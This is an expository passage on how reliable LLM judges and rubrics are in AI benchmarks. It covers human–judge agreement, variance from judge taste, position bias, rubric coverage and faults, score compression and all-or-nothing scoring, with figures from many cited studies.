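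In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks with pass-or-fail criteria, people agreed on 99.8% of verdicts, and an automatic grader agreed with them on 96.2%. *MKA* treats human agreement as the ceiling, which does little harm here because 99.8% is so close to 100%.

Agreement was much lower in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), where graders wrote their own rubrics before scoring. Two people gave scores within ten percentage points of each other 46.7% of the time, and a person and the automatic grader did so 40% of the time. Much of the apparent precision of rubric scores may therefore depend on someone having already decided for the graders what earns credit.

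### Five ways to use the same judge

The method of grading also matters. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways to have a language model score open-ended answers:

- give it the whole rubric in one prompt
- have a model rewrite the rubric in more detail first
- check each item on a list separately
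- break the rubric into weighted sub-criteria
- let a program search for the best prompt

They tested these methods on student essays, answers to specialised biology questions, AI agents' attempts to order DNA, and responses to harmful requests. They measured the average distance from the experts' score, as a percentage of the scale.

The single prompt usually did best. It reduced the error by 9 to 25 percentage points relative to baseline graders. But the baselines also used a single prompt, with weaker models, so this gain reflects the choice of model and not the method. Comparing methods on the same model is more informative. When GPT-4.1 graded responses to harmful requests, its error was 9.8% with the single prompt, 23.5% with sub-criteria, 43.6% with the rewritten rubric and 46.9% with the optimised prompt. An agreement figure for GPT-4.1 as a judge is therefore hard to interpret without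 knowing which prompt it used.

Dev and colleagues also recruited three non-experts to grade the essays and three others to grade the biology answers. After allowing for differences between individual graders, GPT-4.1's error was 3 points lower than theirs on essays and 1.5 points lower on biology. Only the essay difference was statistically significant, and six people are too few to say much about non-experts in general.

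The lowest errors on the four sets ranged from about 4 to 12%. Dev and colleagues suggest that the sets may not measure further improvement, because some of the experts' scores may be wrong and some questions may be ambiguous. Progress in grading could therefore appear to stall for the same reasons as progress in the models. The DNA set is especially hard to judge because only one expert graded each attempt, so agreement between experts can't be measured.

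### Rubrics against side-by-side comparison

Agreement figures alone don't show which method of grading is better at recognising good work. *JudgmentBench* (2026) tested this more directly with 51 lawyers and 30 legal tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause in a client's favour. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three intended levels of quality, with instructions to make the work excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including precision and depth of analysis.

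On some tasks, a lawyer scored one answer from each level with a rubric written by legal experts. On other tasks, the lawyer compared the answers in pairs. The researchers combined the verdicts for each task into a ranking and calculated its correlation with the intended order, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average correlation was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. For two neighbouring levels, comparisons put the better answer first 88% of the time and rubrics 57%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Comparisons were also faster, with a median of 1.9 minutes, compared with 4.7 for rubrics.

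GPT-5.4 showed a similar pattern as a judge. Its correlation with the intended order was 0.421 when it used comparisons and −0.250 when it used rubrics, so its rubric scores tended to reverse that order.

If the three levels had been three successive models, the rubric scores would often have plateaued or fallen where lawyers comparing the answers saw improvement. The rubric still had room for higher scores, since the lawyers' scores were spread widely over the available range. Rubric scores can therefore fail to reflect an improvement long before answers start to earn full marks.

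The size of the difference may be partly due to how the answers were made. The instruction to write excellent work may have changed the style in ways that lawyers notice when they compare answers side by side, even if the legal substance was no better. If so, the rubric scores were correct not to reflect the change in style. All six qualities also rose together in these answers. Real models often improve in one respect and get worse in another, and a rubric might handle such cases better.

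The lawyers' rubric scores had a reliability of 0.442, usually considered moderate, but the resulting rankings had almost no relation to the intended order. The researchers couldn't calculate an equivalent figure for the comparisons because no two lawyers judged the same pair of answers. They found the difference between the methods by checking the rankings against the intended order, rather than by measuring agreement between lawyers.

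### When graders share a mistake

Two copies of PHYBench's grading program would always give the same score, and both would mark a correct formula wrong if it were written in an unexpected form. People can also agree on the wrong things. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) describes a 2021 comparison of experts and paid crowd workers who rated the same summaries. The crowd workers agreed with each other slightly more than the experts did in their first round of rating, but the two groups' average scores were almost uncorrelated. An automatic grader trained to match the crowd could have looked reliable while missing what the experts valued.

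High agreement between language models is just as ambiguous. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) describes an astronomy study in which two leading models from different companies gave the same label in 67 of 90 cases, with a kappa of 0.60. The kappa between two human graders was only 0.17. The models' agreement alone doesn't show whether they applied the definitions more consistently than the people did or learned the same habits from similar training data.

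RuVerBench has labels to check the judges against. Peng and colleagues used them to compare the mistakes of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. They found an overlap of only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding sessions, and concluded that the mistakes depend more on the judge than on the difficulty of the criterion. On coding sessions, for example, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional steps as requirements, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps.

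However, these overlaps are larger than chance would produce. The three judges made mistakes on roughly 7% of the research cases and 13% of the coding cases, so if their mistakes were independent, the overlaps would be no larger than about those percentages. Some cases evidently mislead several judges at once or have wrong labels.

Majority voting helps less when graders make the same mistakes. If three experts are each right 82% of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority verdict is right about 91% of the time. But when Peng and colleagues had the same LLM judge vote repeatedly, nearly all the improvement came within the first three to five votes. More votes average out a judge's random variation but not its consistent mistakes. Using different judges can correct some of those too, but if they all reject the same valid answer, the model still loses the point.

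## Experiments that separate item noise from judge noise

When two models get similar scores from an LLM judge, an evaluator who wants to tell them apart can add items or judges. Agreement statistics don't show which would help more, because they measure how often judges disagree, not how much the disagreement affects the comparison between models. To find out, researchers use a crossed design, in which every judge scores every model on every item, ideally several times.

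### Strictness and taste

Suppose one judge gives model A an average of 4.0 out of 5 and model B 3.6, while a second judge gives A 3.0 and B 3.2. The second judge is stricter by 0.7 points on average, but a uniform difference in strictness would leave A ahead by 0.4. The second judge also favors B more than the first does, perhaps because B writes shorter answers. We can call a judge's consistent preference for particular models its taste.

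Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, measures how much judges' strictness and taste, among other effects, contribute to scores. It treats each score as an overall average plus separate contributions from the model, the item, the judge, every combination of them, and random variation. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, describes how researchers estimate the variance of each contribution from a crossed experiment, then use the estimates to predict how reliable a test with other numbers of items and judges would be.

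Separating item noise from judge noise requires scores from more than one judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains that a single judge's errors merge with the differences between the answers, and no statistic can separate them afterwards. Researchers also need repeated runs, because in a single run a judge's consistent reaction to a particular answer looks the same as a random error.

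If all models answer the same items and face the same judges, the error variance of a model's average score is

σ_δ² = σ_si²/n_i + σ_sj²/n_j + σ_sij²/(n_i·n_j) + σ_e²/(n_i·n_j·n_r)

Here n_i, n_j and n_r are the numbers of items, judges and runs, and the s stands for system, another word for the model under test. The term σ_si² is large when models do unusually well or badly on particular items, and σ_sj² when judges have different tastes. The term σ_sij² covers a judge's reaction to one model on one item, and σ_e² is random variation between runs. Reliability is the share of the variance in models' scores that reflects real differences between them:

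Eρ² = σ_s²/(σ_s² + σ_δ²)

where σ_s² is the variance of the averages that the models would get over all possible items and judges. Researchers usually want a reliability of at least 0.8.

The difficulty of the items and the strictness of the judges don't appear in the formula, because they raise or lower all the models' scores equally. For example, *ARE-bench* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, compared two judges on 9,874 checklist verdicts. Qwen3.8 Flash gave a pass in 88% of them and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 82%. DeepSeek was the stricter judge in 648 of their 715 disagreements. Yet on a subset of 20 tasks, their rankings of seven models had a correlation of 0.96. Strictness still matters if an evaluator uses different judges for different models.

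### The limit for a single judge

With one judge, n_j is 1. As the number of items grows, every term in the error variance shrinks towards zero except σ_sj², so reliability can't rise above

σ_s²/(σ_s² + σ_sj²)

Adding more items can't remove a judge's bias, because the bias applies to all of them. If a judge gives one model an extra 0.2 points for its writing style, going from 50 questions to 50,000 makes the estimate of that model's average much more precise, but the estimate still includes the extra 0.2. Averaging in scores from another judge with different biases can cancel some of it.

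Running the same judge again doesn't correct for its preferences either. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scores varied two to four times as much across three judges as across ten runs of one judge, although some of that variation came from differences in how strict the judges were. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), having the model answer again produced 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as rerunning the judge.

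*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that a large test with one judge can be misleading. Messing had LLM judges score answers from Chatbot Arena, calculated ordinary 95% confidence intervals from one judge's scores with one prompt, and checked how often the intervals contained the average over three judges and five prompts. The intervals did reasonably well with 100 comparisons per sample, but with 2,000 they contained that average only 78% of the time, because the extra data narrowed them around one judge's scores with one prompt. Messing didn't separate the judge's taste from its strictness and the effect of the prompt, which also contribute to these errors.

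The limit applies to how well a test can tell models apart. A model can score 5 out of 5 on a test with a reliability limit of 0.6, whereas a grader that rejects correct answers lowers the highest score a model can expect. But a low limit can still produce a plateau. If a new model is slightly better than the last one but the judge rates its style slightly lower, the score stays flat however many questions the evaluator adds.

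### Anand's experiment

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured the limit with about 350,000 judgments. The main part of the experiment covered 42 systems, made up of 14 models with three prompt configurations each. Nine LLM judges each scored every answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The questions came from three tests of open-ended chat (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and from a set that Anand had screened for questions on which models' scores differed widely.

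Three of the nine judges were included to test the method: a deliberately weak model, an older model, and a copy of another judge reached through a different provider. Anand treats the other six, all current models, as the main panel. The table shows the limits for both panels and the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 with 30 items and three runs.

| Question set | Limit for one judge, from nine | Limit for one judge, from six | Judges needed, from nine | Judges needed, from six |
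|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |
| Screened set | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |

A limit of 0.600 means that the judges' tastes add 0.4 units of variance for every 0.6 from real differences between systems. Averaging two judges' scores halves the taste variance, so with unlimited items the reliability is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. With three judges it is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.133), or 0.82.

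The table gives 25 judges for MT-Bench instead of three because it assumes only 30 items. By Anand's variance estimates, reliability with 30 items would not exceed about 0.82 even with unlimited judges. With MT-Bench's full 80 questions, five judges and a single run would reach about 0.81. Anand advises evaluators to add judges before adding items, but on MT-Bench that only makes sense once there are enough items.

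The limit also depends heavily on which judges count as acceptable. Removing the three unusual judges raises the limit above 0.8 on three of the four sets and almost to 0.8 on MT-Bench. Anand concludes that a single current judge still can't reach 0.8 on MT-Bench, however many items are used, but the 95% interval for that limit runs from 0.68 to 0.87, so this is far from certain. The six judges also come from only two companies, and a broader panel might give a lower limit. In a separate test with open models, Anand found that judges from different model families disagreed about twice as much as judges from the same family.

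Human raters also have individual tastes. Anand applied the same analysis to summaries that experts and crowd workers had rated, and the results imply a limit of about 0.75 for a single expert, 0.60 for a crowd worker and 0.88 to 0.93 for an LLM judge. This is only one, fairly old task, but it suggests that replacing the LLM judge with one person wouldn't solve the problem.

### How small a gain can one judge detect?

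Reliability describes a whole group of models, while a developer usually wants to know whether one model is better than another. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest gap between two measured scores that would be statistically significant:

MDD = 1.96·√(2σ_δ²)

The 2 accounts for error in both models' scores. With one judge, one run and each benchmark's usual number of items, Anand's minimum detectable differences range from 0.41 to 1.24 points on the 0-to-5 scale. For MT-Bench, the minimum is 0.63 points with 30 items and 0.54 with the usual 80. Anand's estimates imply that it would still be about 0.47 with unlimited items.

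Published gains are often smaller than this. Anand collected 60 improvements that papers had measured with LLM judges and converted them to the same scale, where the median was 0.28 points. Seventeen of the 60 were on MT-Bench, and all 17 were below that benchmark's minimum detectable difference.

The 17 improvements may still be real. Anand's figures come from a varied collection of models, but papers often compare two versions of the same model. A judge's taste probably affects both versions' scores in similar ways, so much of its effect would cancel, and the true threshold would be lower. Most of the other 43 improvements were on tests that Anand didn't measure. The formula is lenient, though, because a test will detect a true gap equal to the minimum detectable difference only about half the time. The gap has to be about 1.4 times as large for a test to detect it four times out of five.

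Steady progress can therefore look like a plateau. If each new model were 0.15 points better than the last on MT-Bench, a test with one judge and 80 questions would usually show no significant difference between consecutive models. After four such gains, the test would have a slightly better than even chance of detecting the total improvement.

### Changing what the judge has to do

Anand's judges used the same general instructions for every question set. To see how much this mattered, Anand reran MT-Bench with the benchmark's own instructions, 1-to-10 scale, and reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. On the systems, questions and judges common to both tests, the limit rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed to reach 0.8 with 30 items fell from 18 to 3. This comparison used eight judges, so the match between its 0.798 and the six-judge figure is a coincidence.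 Each judgment cost no more than before. Anand changed the instructions, the scale and the reference answers together, so the result doesn't show which of them helped.

Extra items improve reliability less and less as it approaches its limit. With MT-Bench's own method, one judge needs 77 items for a reliability of 0.75 and 209 for 0.78, and no number of items is enough for 0.80.

Pairwise comparison raised the limit much further. In a smaller experiment, four judges compared 12 systems against GPT-4o mini on 24 questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders. The limit for one judge was 0.986 (interval 0.934 to 1.000). Judges who use a scale differently can still agree on which of two answers is better.

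However, the limit was high partly because the systems differed so much, with win rates from 10% to 87%. Without the oldest models, it fell slightly, to between 0.954 and 0.974. For systems of nearly equal quality, even small differences in taste matter. The minimum detectable difference was 10.1 percentage points with 500 questions and 9.8 with 805, and Anand's variance estimates imply about 9.2 with unlimited questions. The median published gain in win rate was 7.0 points, and 37 of the 53 gains that Anand collected were too small to detect at the usual number of questions. By these figures, most of the error comes from the judges' tastes and would remain with any number of questions, although Anand attributes the undetectable gains to the small number of questions.

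Pairwise judging also introduces position bias. In Anand's experiment, a system's win rate was 8.6 points higher when its answer came first than when the same answer came second, a difference larger than the median published gain. The advantage varied between systems and reached 25 points for one, so position bias can change the systems' ranking as well as their scores.

Other experiments found the same bias, though its size depends on the judge. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of twelve LLM judges, the judges picked whichever answer came first in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second in 4.2%. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that when judges had to pick a winner, swapping the answers reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for one judge and 53% for another.

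As Stanford AIMS Lab points out, a judge that always favours the first answer is perfectly consistent, so a reliability figure alone can't reveal position bias. Evaluators can detect the bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders, and averaging the two results largely cancels it.

Balancing the order of the answers doesn't remove differences between judges' preferences, which can be much larger than Anand's pairwise result suggests. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges compare answers from nine systems in 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests, each in both orders. The correlation between the judge's ranking and the ranking from people's votes was 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but only 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna.

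Random error can't explain Luna's result. Among the pairs of systems on which people had a clear preference, Luna's verdicts also favored one system by a statistically significant margin on 14, and on seven of those 14 they favored the system people liked less. The voters aren't necessarily right, but judges whose rankings agree with the votes to such different degrees must also disagree with each other, so Anand's 0.986 doesn't apply to pairwise judging in general.

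### Do other crossed experiments agree?

*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate crossed experiment in which five models each answered MT-Bench's 80 questions ten times and then judged all the answers. Three different models came first, depending on the judge. In repeated random draws of a single judge, that judge's top model differed from the full panel's about half the time. This rate hardly changed when the answers per question were increased from 5 to 50 by resampling, as the formula predicts.

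Applying the limit formula to the average scores in their paper gives about 0.57, close to Anand's 0.600. As in Anand's experiment, the result depends on the weakest judge. The limit rises to about 0.77 without Qwen 2.5 7B, which scored itself level with the top model although the panel ranked it last. These figures are rough because they come from only five models, but they support Anand's main result and the importance of choosing judges carefully.

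Zhu and colleagues also tested conversations about mental health, where the calculated limit is about 0.74. Four of the five judges ranked the models in the same order, and a single judge's top model differed from the panel's only 20% of the time. The researchers suggest that specific criteria may have reduced the influence of the judges' stylistic preferences.

The proposed remedy is to rotate the judges, so that each one scores an equal share of the answers. This takes no more judgments than using one judge throughout. With five judgments per question on MT-Bench, it reduced the share of wrong winners from 51% to 20%. The study defined a wrong winner by the panel's own ranking, though, so rotation can't correct a preference that all five judges share.

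An experiment with human raters shows the same limit in a more extreme form. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) had three people rate the emojis that eight models chose to summarise 290 sentences. The reliability was 0.336. Reaching 0.8 would take 27 raters, and with three raters no number of sentences would be enough. An ordinary analysis that ignored the raters' tastes found significant differences between 19 of the 28 pairs of models, but none was significant once the three people were treated as a sample of possible raters.

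*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) places more emphasis on item noise. Four judges scored ten models, with ten runs each. For the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, four to six of the nine gaps between neighbouring models on a leaderboard were too small to be significant, which Ayyagari traced to the limited number of questions. But this analysis measures how certain one judge's ranking is, not whether another judge would agree. When Ayyagari compared judges on Arena-Hard, Gemini and the two Claude Sonnet judges put 18 to 29% of model pairs in opposite orders, although some answers had been cut short, which may have affected the result.

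More judges can also make a score more reliable without making it much more accurate. When Anand went from one judge and 10 items to nine judges and 50 items on the rated summaries, reliability rose from 0.711 to 0.959, but the correlation with the experts' ranking rose only from 0.596 to 0.710. Judges may share a preference that has little to do with quality, and the formula then counts the effect of that preference as a real difference between models. On the three public question sets, answer length accounted for 13 to 17% of the variance between systems.

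These limits come mostly from chat tests that are several years old, and they may not apply to current agent benchmarks. In *ARE-bench*, where judges check specific requirements, three judges ranked the seven models in nearly the same order. This agreement is encouraging, but seven models and 20 tasks are too few to show whether judges can separate the best models.

The best models are the hardest to separate. When Anand kept only ten leading models, differences between systems fell to 2.8% of the variance on MT-Bench, compared with 15.7% on Arena-Hard. Adjacent systems in the top ten were about 0.01 points apart on average, and a single judge put them in the wrong order 45 to 49% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The models may be that similar in quality, or the questions may be too easy to reveal their differences. Ayyagari's main judge gave an average score of 9.58 out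 of 10 on MT-Bench, which leaves little room for a better answer to score higher.

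## Experiments on rubrics and scoring scales

A near-perfect average like the one on MT-Bench can come from the scoring scheme or from easy questions. Answers may keep improving after they meet every criterion in a rubric, or a scheme may give full marks for matching a human expert and nothing extra for beating one. Requiring answers to meet every criterion to pass lowers the ceiling, because occasional mistakes by the judge on single criteria then fail many answers.

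### When the criteria run out

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes two answers to a question about hydration that tied on a human-written checklist because both met every item. The LLM judge had to pick one, so it added its own criterion and chose the answer it rated as fitting healthy habits slightly better.

*RuACT* (2026) measured how often answers that tie on a criterion still differ in quality. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered each medical question eight times. Without seeing the earlier verdicts, a separate LLM judge then scored each answer from 0 to 1 on the criteria that all eight answers had met or all eight had failed. The scores differed between answers for 71% of the criteria that all eight had met and 29% of those that all eight had failed.

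The 71% is probably too high because it counts differences of any size, and some must be noise in the second judge's scores. No medical expert checked them.

The researchers also had a language model split the criteria that every answer met into narrower ones. On new answers, a measure of variation in the verdicts then rose from 0.053 to 0.365, but the rubric scores' agreement with the separate judge's view of quality rose only from 57.7% to 60.8%. The narrower criteria were evidently much better at breaking ties than at favouring the better answer. They did carry some information, since shuffling them reduced agreement to 53.6%.

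Pass-or-fail items have the same problem once every model passes them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) had judges compare answers already marked correct, and found that the comparisons still helped predict differences between models. This benefit shrank when the analysis included only items that more of the models had solved. It shrank most in science, where answers are often short, and least in agent tasks, where two models can reach the same result in very different ways.

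### Must a finite rubric miss something?

A counting argument suggests that every rubric can distinguish only a limited number of quality levels. Five yes-or-no criteria with equal weights allow only six scores, from zero to five. Unequal weights allow at most 2⁵, or 32. If answers have more than 32 levels of quality, at least two answers of different quality must get the same score. A longer rubric has more possible scores, but still a finite number.

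*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), cites similar work by Gupta and colleagues, which found that complex reward functions (the formulas that score a model's answers during training) are hard to approximate with fixed rubrics.

The counting argument shows that ties between unequal answers must exist, but not that they matter. For a question about the boiling point of water, one criterion covers everything that matters. For a legal memo, the differences that a good rubric leaves out might be trivial. A rubric can also include a broad criterion, such as "the argument is as persuasive as possible", scored from 0 to 100. The rubric then nominally covers everything, but its scores are only as fine as the judge's ability to tell persuasive arguments apart.

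Evaluators therefore have to measure how much a rubric leaves out. Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash random subsets of human-written rubrics and had it choose the better of two answers. Its accuracy rose from 75.4% with two criteria to 85.3% with eight, so the short rubrics left out criteria that mattered. But most of the full rubrics have only four to six criteria, so the experiment can't show whether twenty would do better.

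In *Rubricon* (2026), headroom means a rubric's ability to detect quality differences between the answers of future, more capable models. The paper recommends the fewest criteria that still provide headroom, coverage and a clear separation of good answers from bad ones, because each extra criterion adds expense and another chance for the judge to make a mistake.

### Changing the rubric and keeping the judge

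The main experiment in *RubricBench* separates the effect of the rubric from that of the judge. The researchers collected 1,147 pairs of answers with a known human preference. Seven language models judged the pairs with no rubric, then with a rubric they had written themselves, and then with one written by people who hadn't seen the answers. The accuracy of three of the judges was:

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human-written rubric |
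|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The seven judges scored between 22 and 28 points higher with human-written rubrics than with their own, and typically about 27. The gain would probably be smaller on ordinary answers, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted. This choice is also why some judges did worse than chance without a rubric.

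The models' own rubrics often left out the most important requirements. One user asked for Java code to convert SQL queries into another query language in "all the cases", which isn't realistic. The human rubric required an answer to say so and to state which queries it covered. The model's rubric assumed full coverage was possible and required particular libraries, so it favoured an answer that falsely claimed to cover everything over an honest partial solution. Under a rubric like that, a model that gets better at recognising impossible requests will lose points.

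With the human rubrics, the judges' accuracy levelled off near 85%. Six of the seven judges scored between 82.5% and 85.3%. Without a rubric, they had ranged from 38.8% to 57.3%. A stronger judge didn't help, since Gemini 3 Pro did slightly worse than the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to ambiguous preferences and to judges that misapplied the rubric. In one case, the rubric required a complete piece of replacement code. The judge noted that one answer lacked it but chose that answer because it explained the problem better. The 85% may also reflect missing rubric criteria or mistakes in the human preferences, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

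### Planting faults in rubrics

If a rubric can hold scores down, evaluators need a way to find its faults before they use it. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested whether statistics can find these faults. From 60 expert-written rubrics for GDPval and Terminal-Bench tasks, they made 720 damaged copies, each with one known type of fault. For example, they deleted criteria, merged several into one, or rewrote them so that a model could satisfy them without doing the work.

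They then calculated 17 statistics for each rubric. For one of these, GPT-5.5 played five experts who voted on whether each criterion was essential to the task. A simple classifier used the changes in the statistics to identify which of eight faults a copy contained. It was right 75.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. Claude Opus 4.8, which read the rubrics and named the fault directly, was right 56.7% of the time.

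The classifier had an advantage in this comparison because it used the difference between each damaged rubric and its undamaged original, while Claude saw only one version. An evaluator who suspects a rubric is faulty also has no undamaged original to compare it with. Claude also had to recognise undamaged rubrics, but did so only 18% of the time, usually reporting a fault that wasn't there.

The results for deleted criteria matter most for plateaus. The simulated experts still considered the remaining criteria essential after deletion, so a rubric with important gaps can look sound when someone checks it one criterion at a time. Merging criteria even improved one measure of relevance, because a merged criterion relates to more of the task.

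Aich and colleagues also found problems in the original rubrics. Of the 48 rubrics whose weights they could assess, 10 tended to give more points to criteria that the simulated experts considered less essential, though real experts might disagree with the simulated panel about some of these. On the average rubric, an answer could fail an essential criterion and still keep up to 95% of the points. A new model that fixes such a failure might score only five percentage points higher, even if the failure had made the earlier answer useless.

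### When the verdict doesn't follow the rubric

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely LLM judges' overall verdicts on Arena-Hard followed their scores on individual criteria. Four judges compared models' answers with those of a baseline model on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. The paper used regression to predict the verdict from the five scores.

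The five scores left 26% of the variation in GPT-4o mini's verdicts unexplained, and 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, they left about 71% unexplained when the model reasoned before answering and about 90% when it didn't. Using more complicated combinations of the scores made little difference.

An unexplained verdict can still be right, since it may reflect something important that the rubric omits. But if a judge gives such verdicts, adding a criterion to the rubric may not affect them. These judges are fairly old, and current ones may follow their rubrics more closely. The problem doesn't arise on benchmarks such as HealthBench, where a program adds up the points for individual criteria.

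The five criteria also separated the models little better than one would have, because model rankings on most pairs of criteria had correlations above 0.93. Better models may be better at nearly everything, or the judges may have formed one general impression and repeated it for each criterion.

Arena-Hard then converts the verdicts into ratings using Elo, a system from chess that turns wins and losses into a single ranking. A regression on the five criteria explained almost all the variation in the resulting ratings. Feuer and colleagues warn that the ranking hides how loosely the original verdicts followed the rubric.

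### Judges that avoid the top of the scale

A scale from 1 to 5 leaves less room for scores to rise than it seems to if the judge rarely gives a 4 or 5. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found this pattern on ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners that two trained people had rated. In the human labels, 36.3% of the ratings were 4 or 5. The share was at most 4.2% for three LLM judges and for Jev, a model that returns probabilities for the permitted scores without writing an explanation.

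Random errors in the human labels can't explain this difference, because they would leave some labels too low and others too high. When Jev chose a level directly, it matched the human label exactly on only 13.4% of ratings, and 99.5% of its errors were below the label.

Part of the gap comes from rounding. Nearly half of the labels were averages halfway between two levels, and the researchers rounded these up. Rounding them down would have raised Jev's exact matches to 29.1%, but its scores would still have been too low on average.

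A test on another dataset also provides evidence against random label errors, which should be most common where human raters disagree. When Jev rated the factual accuracy of answers to everyday questions, it matched the label on 46.3% of the answers the raters disagreed on, but on only 17.4% of those they rated unanimously. The second figure comes from just 23 answers.

The direction of the errors doesn't show whether the judges or the human raters were right. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters had learned in training what to expect from school pupils who are still learning English. The judges had only short descriptions, such as "Some errors in grammar and usage" for level 3, and a note that level 5 meant "native-like facility". Given that wording, a low score for a good learner's essay is defensible. Rao and Callison-Burch proposed their explanation after seeing the results,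 and nobody has yet tested it by giving the judges sample essays for each level.

Adding one level to every score raised exact matches to between 47% and 60%, depending on the judge. The two human raters matched each other exactly 51% of the time. The order of the essays was already reasonable, since Jev's ranking had a correlation of 0.48 with the average human rating, about the same as between the two human raters.

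However, adding a level doesn't restore the lost range. When the human label rose by one level, the judges' scores rose by only 0.29 to 0.44 of a level on average. Label noise explains some of this, since one human rater's score rose by only 0.50 of a level when the other's rose by one. But the judges compressed the scale further, so a real improvement in the essays would look smaller than it is.

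By contrast, Decider, an automatic judge model from Perplexity that works like Jev, matched the ELLIPSE labels 51.0% of the time in its best configuration, without any adjustment.

### Do more levels or clearer criteria help?

A longer scale doesn't guarantee finer distinctions. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), twelve judges marked exam answers by six writers. Removing the criteria and levels hardly changed the marks as long as the judges kept the official answer. On the essays, the six writers' marks differed by at most 4% of full marks, even with a 26-level rubric. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell them apart. We can't know which without human marks.

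In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced a vague criterion about contradictions in a character's personality with an instruction to count the contradictions. No contradictions earned 10 points, one earned 7, two earned 4, and three or more earned 1. On the 20 conversations that had divided the judges most, the standard deviation between two strong judges' scores fell from 0.39 to 0.06. A much weaker judge, Qwen2.5-7B, disagreed with the others as much as before.

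When the strong judges counted differently, though, the new scale magnified their disagreement, because one extra contradiction costs three points.

Huang and colleagues also report that countable criteria separated models better in a role-playing test, widening the largest gap from 42% to 57% of the scale. Their raw figures don't support this, because the gap was 1.67 points on a scale from 1 to 5 and 3.67 points on a scale from 1 to 10, or 42% and 41% of the available range. The experiment is good evidence that clear criteria help capable judges agree, but not that such criteria give better models more room to score higher.

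### When an answer must meet every criterion

Suppose a judge overlooks 5% of the criteria that an answer meets. An answer that meets all 20 criteria in a rubric then scores 95% on average. But if the answer passes only when the judge accepts all 20, and the judge's mistakes are independent, it passes about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). In general, if a judge accepts a share s of the criteria an answer meets, the ceiling for K criteria under this all-or-nothing rule is s^K.

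The 5% error rate is realistic, since the best judges on RuVerBench were about 95% accurate on research reports. But the ceiling depends heavily on whether the errors are independent, and the same average error rate can put it anywhere from 0 to 95%. If the judge always rejects the same one of the 20 criteria, perfect answers score 95% but never pass. If all the mistakes fall on one answer in twenty, perhaps because the judge can't open the file, 95% of perfect answers pass.

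If the mistakes are independent, taking the majority of three verdicts on each criterion raises the ceiling from 36% to 86%.

An all-or-nothing rule also has the advantage of magnifying progress near the top. If a model improves from meeting 95% of criteria to meeting 99%, its average score rises by only four points. With 20 independent criteria and a perfect judge, its all-or-nothing score rises from 36% to 82%. A judge that overlooks 5% of met criteria shrinks this gain from 46 points to about 16, still much more than four. But the all-or-nothing score is noisier, because each task contributes only a pass or a fail.

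*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) applies such a rule to 70 workplace questions about spreadsheets, with about 11 criteria each. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3% of its attempts, and the median model passed 19.3%. If every task had 11 equally difficult, independent criteria and the judge were perfect, these scores would mean that the models met about 92% and 86% of the criteria. So a large difference on the leaderboard can come from a fairly small difference in how much of the work the models get right.

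The judge probably isn't holding these scores down. If it independently misgraded each of 11 criteria 5% of the time, the ceiling would be about 57%, well above the best score. The judge can also open the spreadsheet and run code to check an answer. Garre and colleagues examined four failed attempts, and in each the model had left out information in the file. In one, it missed three tenancies listed on a separate sheet. Scores are also still rising, with Gemini 4 Argon 28 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

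Rules for ambiguous cases can lower the ceiling further. On *ShellBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on everyday tasks, an attempt doesn't pass if the judge finds even one criterion ambiguous. A judge that is often unsure will therefore fail good work, even if it never marks a met criterion as unmet.

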